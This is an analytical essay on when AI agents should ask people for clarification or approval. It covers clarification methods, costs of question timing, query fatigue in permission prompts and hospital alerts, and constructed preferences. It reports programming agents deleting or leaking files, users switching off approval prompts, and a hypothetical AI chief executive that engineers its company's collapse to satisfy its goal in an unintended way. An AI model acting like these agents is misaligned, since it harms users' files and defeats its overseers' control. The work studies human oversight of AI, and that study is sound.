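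To estimate the value of asking, REVOIR writes five candidate questions. For each question and each reading, the model simulates the reply of a user who meant that reading. REVOIR then updates its weights as if the reply were real, drafts a new answer and scores it. The value of asking a question is the average score over all the readings, minus the cost of the exchange. If the best question is worth more than answering immediately, REVOIR asks it and repeats the process with the real reply. Otherwise it answers.

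In this test, the penalty for a message depended on its length. Users had a budget for the number of words they were willing to read and write per message. There was no penalty within the budget, but beyond it the penalty rose steadily, and at twice the budget it equalled the value of a perfect answer.

In a second test, on the ADAPT benchmark, agents prepared breakfasts in a text simulation for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the share of these preferences that the finished breakfast satisfied. "Familiar" users are those whose profiles the trained clarifier had seen in training.

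| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Trained clarifier | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the trained clarifier, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat always asking by about six points, but only matched it without the examples. For familiar users, the examples included the user's own true profile, so the results for new users are a fairer test. For new users, REVOIR's lead over always asking was about five points, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points across the four splits of the data.

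REVOIR stopped after about two questions because it estimated that another would hardly change the breakfast, not because asking carried a large penalty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty so low that an expected improvement of a twentieth of a percentage point would have justified a question. Yet an agent that knew the preferences did seven to ten points better, so some of the questions REVOIR rejected may have been worth asking. It may have rejected them because it looks only one question ahead and can miss two questions that are useful only together.

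In the film test with a small Llama model, a version of REVOIR that sought certainty asked up to nine questions per conversation, and its answers never scored above 0.54 out of 1. REVOIR reached 0.55 with fewer than six questions. The difference in quality is slight, and answering immediately scored 0.49, so the clearer result is that many of the extra questions did not improve the answers.

### Correcting the work afterwards

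An assistant can learn what a user wants by asking, or by acting on its best guess and letting the user correct it. Suppose it is 70% sure of its guess, and that answering a question and correcting a mistake each take the user one minute. Asking always takes a minute, while acting first takes the user 0.3 minutes on average, because only wrong guesses need correcting. Asking saves time only if correcting a mistake takes more than about 3.3 minutes.

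REVOIR can account for a user's chance to correct its answer by adding the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting. With the small Llama model and its largest word budget, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and answer quality barely changed. ReAct, a standard prompting method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, asked more questions when corrections were possible, 4.5 instead of 3.8, and received 0.6 corrections. With its smallest word budget, REVOIR asked half as many questions when it could be corrected, but the total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

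This arrangement works only if the user notices the mistake. The simulated user checked every answer against a written statement of what she had meant, and real people seem to be less strict. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave nine people transcripts, told them what to imagine they had meant, and asked whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Of the 89 answers compared, the simulated user had rejected 18. The people accepted ten of those 18, though about six of the ten conflicted with the stated intent. An assistant relying on these people for corrections would have left those errors in place.

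An AI should skip the question only if a mistake would also be easy to undo. When an AI picks the wrong film, the user can correct it in a sentence. If the police AI closes the popular trader's stall, an officer who objects the next morning can also correct it in a sentence, but the trader has already lost a day's income. The AI has to count that loss, as well as the officer's time, when it decides whether to ask.

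An AI can also avoid asking by covering several readings at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did this, for example by naming the actors from four versions of *Miracle on 34th Street*. When allowed some reasoning, it scored higher this way than with any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise long answers. The only drawback of this conservative mix is a longer answer. It suits requests for information, since a list can contain every answer, but not choices between incompatible actions, such as whether a police AI should close a stall or leave it open.

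### Thinking longer and asking less

Reasoning for longer may not make a model better at seeing when it should ask. In the film test, GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low", and its answers improved only a little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar pattern in other reasoning models. They attribute it to the models using the extra reasoning to compose a better answer to the reading they have already chosen. These were small, inexpensive models, so larger ones might behave differently.

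Developers can also train a model to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a model for each question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, as measured by a frozen copy of the model. A second reward encourages asking when the request is ambiguous and discourages it when the request is clear. On questions about financial tables, their trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. The same base model with ReAct asked less often on ambiguous requests (33%) than on clear ones (41%). But this training requires a known correct answer to every example and a label for whether the request was ambiguous, and nobody can supply either for a new conflict between values.

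REVOIR needs no such labels, but it depends on probabilities that a language model generates. When Lin and colleagues tested agents on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. REVOIR's probabilities come from a similar source, and any error in them directly affects its estimate of whether a question is worth asking.

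### Asking in time

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. An agent may take 30 steps to build a table by calendar quarters before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing information from 84 tasks and supplying it in a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the task normally takes. In some tasks the missing information was the goal, such as the format of the result, and in others it was an input, such as where to find the data.

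They conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the work, while clarifying an input keeps its value until about 50%. The figures below are the share of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of code repair.

| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
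|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, tool use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

The steep fall in the benefit of clarifying goals appears only in the tool-use tasks, and comes from just 18 combinations of task and model. In code repair, clarifying the goal after 90% of the work still raised success from 46% to 71%. On a third test, of office work, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and the timing made no clear difference for goals. The contrast between goals and inputs is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. In the tool-use tasks, an answer given after 30% of the work had about a quarter of the benefit of one given after 10%, whether it was about the goal or an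 input. The results better support the view that an early answer usually helps more, and that how quickly the benefit falls with delay depends on how much of the work has to be redone.

Agents that could choose when to ask did not ask early. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 more sessions on the office tasks, gave the agents a tool for asking the user, and warned them that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now old.

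Asking early is harder still when values are ambiguous. A careful agent could notice a missing file format before starting, but the police AI may learn that the street likes the unlicensed trader only after it has interviewed the neighbours and drafted the closure order. A developer can tell an agent to confirm its goal in the first few steps, but the conflict may not have appeared yet.

### Several agents sharing one person

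So far we have considered only the trouble a question causes the person who answers it. If several agents rely on the same person, each question also delays the answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this with a manager whose agents each handle a purchase and each lack one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In every period, an agent can search old records for the requirement, do work that doesn't need it, or wait. It can also submit a question and keep searching or working in the meantime. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. The model assigns a cost to searches, interruptions, answers and every period in which a purchase remains unfinished.

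Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a task's own details can always put the right question first. In their example, the manager is always available. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance that the records contain the answer. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the manager should answer A first, because the expected total cost is 6.10, compared with 6.14 if B goes first. If there is also a task C, with a delay cost of 0.5 and no chance of finding its answer in the records, the manager should answer B first, for a cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. A's agent will probably find the answer in the records while the manager deals with B, which frees the manager for C. A and B are unchanged, so neither agent could have worked out the new order from its own task.

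They solve this by adding up the extra cost that each pair of tasks would incur by sharing the manager. In the simplest case, where both tasks need the manager and have no other work left, the extra cost is the lower of the two delay costs multiplied by the expected wait. If the manager is available half the time and the delay costs are 4 and 1, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, for an extra cost of 2.

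In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method cost on average 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 31% less than asking in random order and 29% less than searching once before asking. But it cost only 1.1% less than a policy that weighed searching, working and asking carefully for each task and ignored the queue. Most of the saving therefore came from properly judging whether each question was worth asking, rather than from coordination. Coordination mattered more in larger sets, and with 48 tasks the advantage over that policy grew to 12%.

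Wang and colleagues also show why counting questions is a poor way to judge an agent. An agent with other work to do can ask immediately and work while it waits, whereas an idle agent may do better to search first. In one of their examples, the chance that the manager has to answer a question rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one unit of other work, and this policy is optimal. REVOIR asks two questions and the trained clarifier asks ten, but this is an advantage only to the extent that the other eight would have burdened someone.

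In the model, an agent can't proceed on its best guess and repair the work later, although REVOIR's results suggest that doing so often uses the fewest resources. In a trial with real language-model agents, a script played the manager and always returned the true requirement.

The ranking problem may be simpler for questions of value than the proof suggests. The order of A and B changed because A might find its answer in the records. When values are ambiguous, every reading already fits the records, so searching them again won't help. Wang and colleagues show that if no search can succeed and the agents have finished their other work, the best order is most urgent first. But somebody still has to compare the urgency of the police AI's question with that of a late delivery.

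### Pricing a question about values

All three studies assume that the person being asked knows the answer. In the film test, the instructions to REVOIR's simulated user include "You know what you meant". The breakfast users had a fixed list of preferences and instructions to stay consistent. Gulati and colleagues inserted the exact text they had removed, and Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct. This assumption is reasonable for delivery times and file formats, which somebody does know.

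Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with an inattentive user who replied to a fifth of the questions with phrases like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still did well. But such replies only withhold information, and the test did not include users who gave wrong answers or had not made up their minds.

In the earlier example of rewards A and B, with payoffs of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), a perfectly reliable answer is worth 4 points. If the answer is right 80% of the time, following it scores 8 on average, so it is worth 2. At 60%, following it scores 6, which the compromise already guarantees, so it is worth nothing. If asking also loses 1 point, the person has to be right more than 70% of the time. A system with an acceptable compromise needs a more reliable adviser than the robot in the off-switch game, which could only act or stop. In that game, an adviser barely better than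 a coin toss could be worth asking when the stakes were evenly balanced.

Deciding whether a question is worth asking also requires a common scale for the outcome and the person's time. For a request, REVOIR scores how well an answer fits what the user meant, and users can set the penalty for a long message themselves. With the police AI, somebody has to decide how many minutes of an officer's attention the AI should take up to avoid wronging a trader. A developer has then already made a value judgement in setting the number used to decide whether to consult anyone about values.

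REVOIR can also undervalue a question because it simulates replies only from users who hold one of the readings already on its list. If all five readings favour closing the stall, every question appears worthless, including an open one that would have led the officer to mention the neighbours' goodwill. The method can use a surprising answer, but its estimate of a question's value leaves out the chance of getting one.

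An answer about values may apply well beyond the case that prompted it. REVOIR counts only the benefit to the current task, which is sensible for a question about one film. But if an officer explains how much a street's goodwill should count against a licensing breach, the police AI can use the answer for the next hundred traders. A gain of 0.1 points per trader would total 10 points, enough to justify a conversation that wouldn't be worthwhile for one stall. A careless answer would affect just as many traders, so the officer's reliability matters more for this kind of question than for one about a single stall.

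## Query fatigue

Query fatigue is the decline in the care people give to each question as questions accumulate. An officer who reads the police AI's first proposal of the day line by line may only glance at the fiftieth. Approval requests are especially prone to this, because "yes" takes one click and lets everybody get back to work. The usual rules for deciding when to ask treat a person's reliability as fixed. REVOIR, for example, subtracts a penalty for each message but assumes that the tenth answer will be as good as the first.

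### Why people say yes

An officer might approve 98 of the police AI's 100 proposals for several reasons. She may have stopped reading them, or 98 may have been harmless, in which case a perfectly careful officer would have approved 98 too. She may also check less because the AI's earlier proposals were sound, which is sensible as long as she looks harder when the stakes rise or the AI starts making mistakes. Or she may have a habit of clicking "yes" on any window that looks like the last one, which can happen even on the first question of the morning, before she is tired.

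Doctors have a similar problem, called alert fatigue, with computer warnings about drugs and overdue tests. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. One is cognitive overload, from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, from seeing the same alert repeatedly. An AI that asks questions less often should cause less overload, but a person might still become desensitised to a few questions that all look alike.

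The catch rate, the share of bad proposals that a person rejects, is a better measure of query fatigue than the approval rate, which can't distinguish fatigue from trust or justified approval. Tracking the catch rate as questions accumulate requires knowing which proposals are bad, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. If the catch rate falls, justified approval can't be the reason, because the person should reject every planted proposal. Trust still could be, since a run of good proposals builds both trust and fatigue.

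### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. When users review its work manually, it shows them a permission prompt before actions such as running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

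The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, which reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is the evidence for query fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may have already had a habit of clicking through prompts, cared little about a practice project, or not understood the commands. Showing them fewer prompts would not have fixed these problems.

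The fall may be partly an artefact. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points instead of following the same people as they tired. Testers who got through 50 prompts in a session may have been hastier from the start.

Anthropic also sells the tool, and it published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer whose database was at risk might have read more carefully. The results omit how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

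The most important limit on applying this result to value ambiguity is that these commands had a right answer. Engineers can build a classifier to block a command they agree is dangerous, but nobody can build one to block the wrong decision about a popular street trader until somebody has settled which decision is wrong. The 89% figure is therefore weak evidence about questions of value. The decline in human attention seems more likely to carry over, although an officer might pay closer attention to cases about her neighbours than to a list of commands.

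Figures from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, while its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so careful users might approve a similar share. The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, so they are quite willing to say no to it. A quarter of interactive sessions now begin in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

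Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users were working on their own projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But a language model graded the harm, flagged sessions are unusual, and the users of the two modes may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it acknowledged in the earlier article that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

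### What a tired approver is worth

In the hotel example, the doubtful Rob expects 10 points if he books without asking, and asking an Alice who never errs would add 8. If she approves every good booking and catches a share *k* of the bad ones, asking adds 8*k*, so its benefit falls in proportion to her catch rate.

| Alice's catch rate | Gain from asking if she refuses no good bookings | Gain from asking if she refuses 3% of good bookings |
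|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.00 | 7.46 |
| 17% | 1.36 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.40 | −0.14 |

Alice provides about a sixth of the protection that Rob could get from a perfect approver at the testers' early catch rate, and a twentieth at their late rate. The last column uses 3% because Claude Code users refuse that share of all permission prompts. If Alice refused 3% of good hotels and caught only 5% of bad ones, Rob would do better not to ask her. But a tired Alice might also refuse fewer good bookings, which would shrink the loss.

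None of this includes Alice's time. If the time she spends answering is worth 1 point and she refuses no good bookings, asking is worthwhile only if her catch rate is above 12.5%. Under these assumptions, Rob should ask her about a hotel early in the day but not about an identical hotel after 50 other questions.

This means that each trivial question reduces the value of later important ones, an effect that is easy to overlook. Suppose Rob starts by asking Alice 50 questions about pillows and newspapers, and her catch rate falls from 17% to 5%. The next hotel question is then worth 0.96 points less, or about 0.02 points per trivial question if the decline is steady. That loss applies to every important question that follows, so with 20 hotels left to book, each trivial question loses Rob about 0.4 points, in addition to the time Alice spends on it. The loss is greatest at the start of the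 day, when most of the important decisions are still to come.

A system that evaluates each question separately will miss the cost of fatigue. Even the model by Wang and colleagues, which accounts for questions delaying one another, doesn't account for replies becoming careless as questions accumulate. *Clinical reminder alert fatigue in healthcare*, a plan for a literature review, notes a similar omission in medical research, where evaluations of computer reminders often consider each reminder individually and not their cumulative effect.

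### Damaged files and programmers' habits

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of programming agents that had deleted, overwritten or leaked files, or had a flaw that made this possible. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, often through "YOLO mode", a setting that lets the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was too unclear for the user to judge, and a few reports involved both.

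Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to fatigue from answering hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but a report that somebody turned off the prompts doesn't establish why they did. Public reports also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people seldom write about the time a prompt worked or the time they ignored one and nothing happened. Still, among the reported cases where it was clear whether the files could be recovered, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

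In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee explained that they had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that eventually "I stopped caring".

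Other interviewees clicked "yes" for reasons that had little to do with fatigue. One read nothing when he had three hours to deliver the work. Several relaxed when the agent ran in an isolated environment, where a mistake could do less damage. In the survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Asking fewer questions might help the person who stopped caring, but it won't remove a deadline, and people relying on an isolated environment may not need help.

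About 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, and nearly half said they read requests carefully. These self-reports may be too generous. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were different people doing different work, but their catch rate of 13.6% is a reason to doubt such claims. Salerno and colleagues themselves suspect that more than a third of people have become less careful.

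They also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. This matters even more for a system that learns human values from people's answers. The doubtful Rob starts out 60% sure that a booking is good. If Alice approves every good booking and catches every bad one, her "yes" should make him certain. If she still approves every good booking but catches only 17% of the bad ones, her "yes" should raise his confidence to 64%, or to 61% if she catches only 5%. If Rob assumes that a tired Alice is checking carefully, he will become certain on almost no evidence. He may then conclude that she likes expensive hotels and stop asking, so her fatigue will affect bookings long after she has rested.

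### What hospitals found earlier

Hospitals had too many alerts long before software agents began asking for permission. The term "alert fatigue" comes from "alarm fatigue", which, according to *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, researchers observed in aviation and nuclear power, where false alarms were common. Although overriding an alert rejects the computer's advice and approving a prompt accepts its proposal, tired doctors and programmers both click whatever lets them continue working.

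Some evidence links the number of alerts to how people respond to them. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on self-reports. Busier wards may produce both more alerts and more tired nurses.

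*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, another recent review, found 48 studies that examined alerts from patient monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. So many alarms were false or required no action that staff began to ignore them, including some that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse. In some hospitals, staff deliberately disabled alarms, much as programmers turn on YOLO mode to stop a coding agent from asking for approval.

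Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* blamed their fatigue on alerts that came at the wrong moment or had nothing to do with their role, as well as on the number of alerts. One clinician dismissed an alert about a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when they opened the chart to look for something else. Some staff felt little fatigue from useless alerts because they had given up relying on them. A person who seems untroubled by an AI's questions may therefore have stopped paying attention to their answers.

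Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, making doctors justify overriding the serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular doctor is likely to ignore. The 2026 review of decision support concludes that each approach has proved feasible, but only in single-site studies. Suppressing alerts based on past responses also carries the risk that Salerno and colleagues describe. If a doctor has been ignoring an important warning because she is tired, the software may learn to stop showing it.

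### Experienced users who interrupt

People who approve everything may still be supervising the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

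Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with beginners checking each action before it happens and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If that is right, more automatic approval does not necessarily mean less oversight, and some apparent fatigue is a sensible decision to watch the work as a whole.

But the interruptions are only weak evidence of good oversight. Somebody who approves every action has little need to interrupt, so the rate would rise when people stopped approving even if they were no more watchful. The news site The Decoder took the figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions have nothing to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody planted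 dangerous actions in these sessions, so there is no catch rate to compare with the testers' 13.6%. An interruption also comes too late for an action that takes a second and can't be undone, such as deleting a file without a backup.

### Fewer and larger questions

If human attention is limited, a system should use it for the questions that matter most, but much of it now seems to go to less important ones. When Anthropic examined individual actions of agents that other companies had built on its models, it found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. This is partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

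One alternative is for the AI to ask about its plan instead of each step. People already seem to divide the work this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Together with the 39% of plans that users reject, this suggests that people engage more with questions about the purpose of the work than about its details.

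That doesn't establish that users would catch more danger in a plan. A user can reject a plan because it is too elaborate or they have thought of something better, and people who ask to see a plan probably intend to discuss it. Anthropic's experiment planted dangerous commands in permission prompts but not in plans. Until somebody tries the same with plans, the 39% shows only that users are willing to disagree, and we won't know whether they can spot the one harmful step.

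Grouping also makes each question harder to answer well. Suppose Rob has 50 hotels to book, all as doubtful as the first. If he asks about them one at a time and the share of bad bookings Alice catches falls steadily from 17% to 5%, averaging 11%, her answers add 44 points in total. If he presents five itineraries of ten hotels each and she still catches 17%, her answers add 68 points. But if she skims the itineraries and catches only 8%, they add 32. Grouping helps only if she catches more than 11% of the bad bookings in the itineraries.

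Choosing when to ask a larger question involves another compromise. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it needed fewer interactions with the user and succeeded as often as before. On 11 other tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agents to serve the goal, so only a careful user could have stopped them. The system still asks before an agent reads a sensitive file, because it can't undo the disclosure of a password.

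Reviewing everything at the end can also waste work, since an early mistake affects everything built on it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the final result. A final review would come too late for a stall that the police AI had already closed.

Questions about values can be grouped in a way that hotel bookings can't. The police AI can ask an officer whether a trader without a licence should get a warning first if the neighbours have no complaints and nobody is in danger, instead of giving her a long list of a hundred stall closures. She can think about that question properly, perhaps with colleagues, and her answer covers most of the hundred cases, so she doesn't have to stay alert through a hundred prompts.

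The AI would still have to bring her the cases the policy doesn't fit, such as a trader whom half the street adores and the other half wants gone. Armstrong's measure of divergence could help select them, but only if the AI is already considering the conflicting readings. If it had never learned that the neighbours' goodwill mattered, the closures would seem routine and the officer would never see them. Before reducing the number of questions, a developer therefore needs some evidence that the AI can tell which ones are trivial. The officer could help provide it by reviewing a random sample of the cases the AI decided not to ask about.

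## People without a settled judgement about new situations

Asking people fewer questions leaves them more attention for each one, but attention doesn't help someone who has no view and can't form one. Even a rested and careful person may have no opinion when an AI asks about a situation that nobody has considered before. Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a thought experiment about a company whose chief executive is an AI.

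### The teddy bears

Developers train the AI to maximise the company's share price, using examples of good and bad decisions by chief executives. Armstrong assumes that they have already prevented the obvious failures, such as the AI hacking the stock ticker. The AI has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, that work as companions and personal assistants. It gives prototypes to the shareholders at their annual meeting. As the AI planned from the start, the public reacts badly, the government bans further production, the company closes, and the shareholders are left with the only such bears in existence. The bears bring them prestige, listen to their troubles and manage their social media accounts very well.

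Nothing in the AI's training resembled this plan, and its designers have no experience of anything like it either. Armstrong describes people as having their own training distribution, which consists of every real or imagined situation about which they have at least a vague preference. Few people have thought hard about the ethics of toys that contain human brain tissue. In the earlier example of clicks and smiles, a developer could tell the AI which she had meant. The designers of the AI chief executive never meant anything about bears, so if the AI asks them, they too must judge without relevant examples.

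Armstrong's own reaction is "I need to think about this more, and I need more information". He is uneasy that the bears come from human brain tissue, but they are not human, and people already keep pets. He would want to know whether the bears can suffer and whether they want anything. He thinks he could decide for or against the AI's plan, depending on the circumstances.

He finds two cases of model splintering in the story, one much easier for the designers to deal with than the other. In the easier case, the AI was supposed to benefit shareholders by raising the share price, but it found a way to benefit them while the price fell to zero. This is surprising but not morally new, and the designers can estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare that with the value of the lost shares. The harder case is whether it is right to create the bears at all, which is a new moral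 question. People can judge it only by connecting it to something they already have feelings about, such as pets, medical uses of human tissue, servants or exciting inventions, and their verdict may depend on which of these comes to mind first.

Armstrong calls people's values in such cases "under- (but not un-)defined". Someone with no opinion about the bears can still rule out a great deal, and people rarely decide that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do. He draws this from ordinary life and offers no experiment to support it. He also concedes that when people extend their values badly, they are more likely than an AI to arrive at something actively evil. He still concludes that an advanced AI has to learn to extend values as people do. Such a system would constantly meet cases like the bears, even as side effects of its other plans. For example, it might found an ordinary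 company and foresee that an employee will spend their salary on making the bears at home.

### Noise, change and absence

Suppose an officer tells the police AI on Monday to close a popular trader's unlicensed stall, and on Friday tells it to leave an almost identical stall alone. She may have a settled preference for leniency that she misreported on Monday because she misread the file. She may have changed her mind for a reason, perhaps after talking to the neighbours on Wednesday. Or she may have had no view until the AI asked, and formed one each time from whatever was on her mind, such as a complaint about litter on Monday and a good lunch from a market stall on Friday.

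| What the officer has | What her two answers contain | How the AI should treat them |
|---|---|---|
| A settled view, reported with noise | The same view, once with an error | Ask again and go with the majority |
| A view that changed for a reason | An old view and a better-informed one | Use the later answer |
| No view until the AI asked | Two passing influences | Treat neither as a report of her values |

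The AI sees the same two answers in all three cases. If it misidentifies the case, it may average the answers when the officer has changed their mind, or treat an answer based on a misread file as a moral discovery. The off-switch game covers an officer who makes random errors but not one who has no view, because it assumes that the human knows what the action is worth before the robot proposes it.

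### Preferences formed while answering

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when someone forms it while answering a question instead of holding it beforehand. *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review of two decades of research, opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third insists they are nothing until he calls them. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, whose version Slovic quotes, thought the evidence about preferences best fit the third umpire.

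Some of that evidence comes from an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Gamblers chose between two bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose the two about equally often, but they set a higher price on the riskier bet about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the bet they had turned down.

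Slovic attributes this partly to what each task draws attention to. People who choose between bets think mostly about the chance of winning, while people who set a price start from the amount they could win, because both are sums of money. An AI with accurate records of the gamblers' answers would find that half of them preferred the safer bet if it learned from their choices, but that almost none did if it learned from their prices.

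People's choices can also conflict with the prices they give when the options involve public values. Slovic describes a study by Irwin and colleagues in which people compared cleaner air with a better computer. About 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic expects people to construct their preferences most when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. An AI also has the most reason to ask people about such decisions.

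A constructed preference can be hard to recognise because the answers that follow it may be consistent. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something. Those whose digits were in the highest fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the lowest fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they seemed to know which of the two they preferred without knowing what either was worth to them.

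The size of that gap is probably not typical. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that an arbitrary number strongly influences people's judgements on average, but has a smaller effect, or none, when the number is obviously random or people have money at stake. Both conditions applied to the students. Researchers have also disputed whether the original findings hold up. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013) argued that the results of a prominent "failure to replicate" those findings were consistent with them. The casino results do not depend on random numbers, so they would still support the case for constructed preferences even if the keyboard figures were exaggerated.

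Ariely and colleagues also found that people's answers depended on which question came first. They paid students to listen to an unpleasant noise and asked how much money they would want for each length of noise. Students who had started with a 100-second noise wanted $5.56 for 300 seconds, while those who had started with a 600-second noise wanted $3.65. In another version, 44 students considered a hypothetical payment for each of three different noises. The payments were 10, 50 and 90 cents, in either rising or falling order. The first figure influenced students' answers more than the latest one did. By the third noise everybody had seen all three figures, but those who had started at 90 cents still wanted 63 cents, compared with 45 cents for those who had started at 10.

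Ariely and colleagues infer that a person's first answer in an unfamiliar area is partly arbitrary, and that the person then keeps later answers in line with it. Their experiments used noises, so they cannot establish that moral judgements work the same way. If moral judgements do, a designer who first hears about the bears as an unusual kind of pet may go on judging them as pets in every later question. Her answers would then be very consistent, and the AI would wrongly conclude that she had held a firm view all along.

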